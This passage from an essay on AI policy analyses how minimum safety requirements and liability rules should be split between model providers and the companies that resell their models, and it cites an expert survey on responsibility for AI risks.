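Weak floors on both companies can still make the product less safe. Suppose the wrapper company must reach 0.45 and the provider 0.1. The provider cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.1, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the provider's floor is 0.2 instead, cutting back saves too little to be worthwhile, so the provider invests 0.25 and the product's safety stays at 0.5.

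If both companies stay in the market, regulation will not backfire when the provider's floor is at least as high as the safety level it would choose without regulation, because the wrapper company will add at least its usual amount on top. Regulation will also not backfire when the product's floor is at least as high as the product's safety would be without regulation.

Somewhat higher minimum safety requirements for both companies can even raise both their profits. Without a rule, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the revenue, so both do too little. Each could promise to do more, but the wrapper company acts last and would gain by breaking its promise. The provider knows this, so it doesn't invest more either.

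A regulator can enforce the bargain between the two companies. If it raises the provider's floor by a small amount ε above the old level and the product's floor by 2ε, the provider's profit changes by δrε − c₀ε² and the wrapper company's by (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε². Both changes are positive when ε is small. In the last row of the table, ε is 0.25 and each company gains 0.0625.

A floor on the provider alone never backfires in the model, but it makes the provider pay for an improvement that mostly benefits the wrapper company, as the table shows. The provider would therefore have reason to oppose it.

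### How far the model applies to misuse

The model assumes that customers pay for safety. A hospital may well pay more for reliable software, but the homework company's pupils pay nothing extra to keep a fraudster off the service, and the pensioner he robs is not a customer. Telephone companies have the same weak incentive to look for fraud among their own customers. If the companies would invest nothing in safety without a law, a floor on the wrapper company could not backfire, because there would be no investment to cut. In practice, providers do monitor for misuse, perhaps to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits, so a floor could lead them to monitor less.

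The model also assumes that the two companies' work is interchangeable. This is roughly true of filtering out obvious requests for scam emails, which either company could do, but only the provider can compare traffic from five stolen accounts at five different companies, because only it sees all five. If the law required a result that depended on this comparison, the provider could not leave the work to the homework company without losing the sale. The risk that a duty will backfire is therefore greatest for work that either company could do.

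A regulator in the model can measure safety exactly and punish any shortfall. In practice, nobody knows how many misusers a monitoring system has missed. The homework company could report catching 17 misusers without anyone else knowing there were 20, and the product's safety might then fall below the floor as well as below its old level.

The proofs cover one provider and one wrapper company. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three wrapper companies in which a safety floor on those companies alone makes all three products less safe, but they leave competition and multiple providers to later work. A real provider may have thousands of customers. If the law covered only a few, training a less safe model for everyone would reduce the provider's revenue from the rest. It could more easily reduce monitoring for the regulated customers alone, since providers already vary what they store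 by customer.

The model also assumes that the wrapper company can only add safety, whereas a real one can damage an AI model's safeguards by retraining it. It leaves out malicious users who move to the least careful reseller, and victims who sue. If the pensioner could recover damages from a provider that had cut its monitoring, the provider would gain less from the cut.

Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. It identifies one way a law can go wrong, but not how often that happens. Researchers could look for the effect under California's companion-chatbot law, which binds only the company that offers the chatbot, by testing whether models' own safeguards on self-harm weakened after it passed. Providers might have kept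 those safeguards strong anyway, because they also have their own chat products to protect.

### Finding the cheapest way to prevent harm

Economists who study accidents often start from a principle associated with Steven Shavell, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies in which that party tends to be the AI developer. The studies also find that the business operating a system can do less to reduce harm as models become more autonomous, or as the gap between the developer's knowledge and its own grows. The paper is about catastrophes, so this evidence applies better to a request for help with a biological weapon than to a request for a fake bank email.

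The principle is less helpful if both companies must act to prevent harm. Suppose misuse of the homework tutor causes $100,000 of harm a year.

| Who takes precautions | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider only | $10,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Homework company only | $5,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Both | $15,000 | $90,000 | $75,000 |

The provider and the homework company together prevent more harm than the sum of what each prevents alone, because the provider can flag a user's code and the homework company can look up the account. A lawmaker who placed the duty only on the better single company would choose the provider and give up $45,000 of net benefit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rule doesn't hold liable is likely to invest too little in reducing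 it. Laufer similarly argues that asking which single company is best placed to prevent harm is the wrong question.

A provider that was solely liable could pay the homework company to do its share of the safety work, or require it to do so by contract. That would solve the problem if the provider could check that work, but it often can't.

Splitting all damages equally can also leave a company with too little reason to take worthwhile precautions. Once the provider has taken its precautions, the homework company's own would prevent another $50,000 of harm, saving the homework company $25,000 in damages. It would therefore take them if they cost $5,000 but not if they cost $30,000, even though $30,000 is still less than the harm prevented. A court can avoid this by deciding which precautions were reasonable for each company and making any company that skipped them pay for all the harm they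 would have prevented.

According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's new AI law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by their relative fault when someone sues under state antidiscrimination law over certain automated decisions. A similar rule for misuse would require a court to compare, say, a provider's weak classifier with a homework company's failure to read its warnings.

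### Resellers that cannot pay, and contracts that move the cost

Liability has little effect on a company that owns far less than the harm it could cause. Suppose the homework company owns $200,000 and its tutor has a 1% chance each year of contributing to $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a precaution that removed the risk for $50,000 would be worth taking. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $2,000 a year. It does better to skip the precaution and risk bankruptcy, and this would still be true if the damages were $100 million.

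Lawmakers could require the precaution directly, before any harm occurs. They could also make resellers carry insurance, since an insurer that faced a $10 million claim would charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Or they could make the provider pay whatever the reseller cannot, which would give the provider a reason to avoid careless resellers. Each option would probably drive some small companies out of business. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* notes a similar worry that liability would keep new developers out, but answers that frontier AI already tends towards natural monopoly. That answer does not apply to wrapper companies, which are cheap to start.

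Even if the law makes the provider liable, its contract with the homework company may contain an indemnity, a promise by that company to cover the provider's losses. If the pensioner won her $10,000 from the provider, the provider could recover all of it from the homework company. After a $10 million disaster, the provider could recover only the $200,000 that the company owns. An indemnity therefore removes much of the provider's reason to prevent small frauds, which are common, but leaves most of its reason to prevent disasters.

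*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes that developers and deployers should share a duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and that developers should not be able to pass this duty down the chain by contract. Blycha and colleagues would make each company liable for failures in whichever layers of a system it controls. They argue that being recorded as the system's owner does not make a business responsible for layers it cannot control.

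A complete ban on indemnities would go too far, because it would protect a homework company that had ignored repeated warnings about a user. The law could let the provider recover losses caused by the homework company's failures, but not losses caused by the provider's own failures. The provider might respond by raising its prices, but that is less of a problem than an indemnity, because a provider that charges a fixed price keeps whatever it saves by preventing harm.

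### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries who should be responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three.

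The experts rated seven groups on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Each expert assessed only risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk. The researchers declared a consensus if more than 60% chose the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it.

Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3. Many experts reasoned that developers make the design decisions that affect everything built on their models.

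The findings on businesses between the developer and the public are less clear. The study separates specialised developers from deployers, and the homework company could be either. In the discussion section, Saeri and colleagues write that deployers and users both had moderate to high responsibility for many risks, but in the results section users' responsibility is moderate at most. They warn that sharing responsibility among many groups could produce an "accountability sink", in which nobody accepts it. They want developers and governments to keep primary responsibility and the other groups to add further layers of protection.

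This is good evidence of what many AI risk specialists believe, but weaker evidence about which law would work. Only about a fifth of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The sample was also mostly from Europe or North America (79%). The survey's definition of responsibility combined a group's obligation to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm, so an expert could give a developer a 5 for being able to prevent fraud without thinking the developer should pay for it.

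The study also did not cover which precautions work or how companies would react to a new duty. Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not necessarily resolve them.

### The case for the company nearest the user

The best argument for putting most duties on the wrapper company is that the danger often depends on how people use a model, as it did with the Kumma teddy bear. Reed and colleagues think users have the fullest understanding of how they will use an AI product, and Laufer accepts that the businesses building on a model know better than its maker how it will be used. The wrapper company can also check ages and close accounts without sending everyone's conversations to a central archive.

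*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target the uses and effects of AI instead of its technical specifications. But it also recommends covering the whole chain of risk for each use, so it only partly supports a rule for wrapper companies alone.

Open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 strengthen the case for placing a duty on the company that deals with users, because no provider monitors a business that runs such a model itself. If the law put every duty on model providers, careless businesses would have a reason to switch to open models. A duty on the company that deals with users would apply whichever model it chose. That company would also be more likely than a foreign developer to fall under the local courts' jurisdiction.

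Supporters of this approach can also reply that Laufer and colleagues' result concerns weak floors. In the worked example, requiring the wrapper company alone to reach 0.60 made the product safer than having no rule. But the company made no profit at that level, so any additional cost would have driven it out of the market. A large bank might absorb the cost of a strict duty that would close a two-person tutoring company.

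These arguments are convincing for duties that depend on knowing the user or the product, such as checking ages and keeping an AI tutor on its subject. They do not show that a wrapper company could detect an attack spread across several companies' accounts, or fix a model that writes bank frauds on request. They also depend on the company wanting to stop misuse, and a relay, which also deals directly with its users, makes its money by hiding them.

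A regulator that still preferred to bind only the wrapper company would have to set the standard above the level of safety the two companies already achieve together. For misuse, the regulator would need to know how many of the twenty cases they catch now, and neither company can count the ones it has missed.
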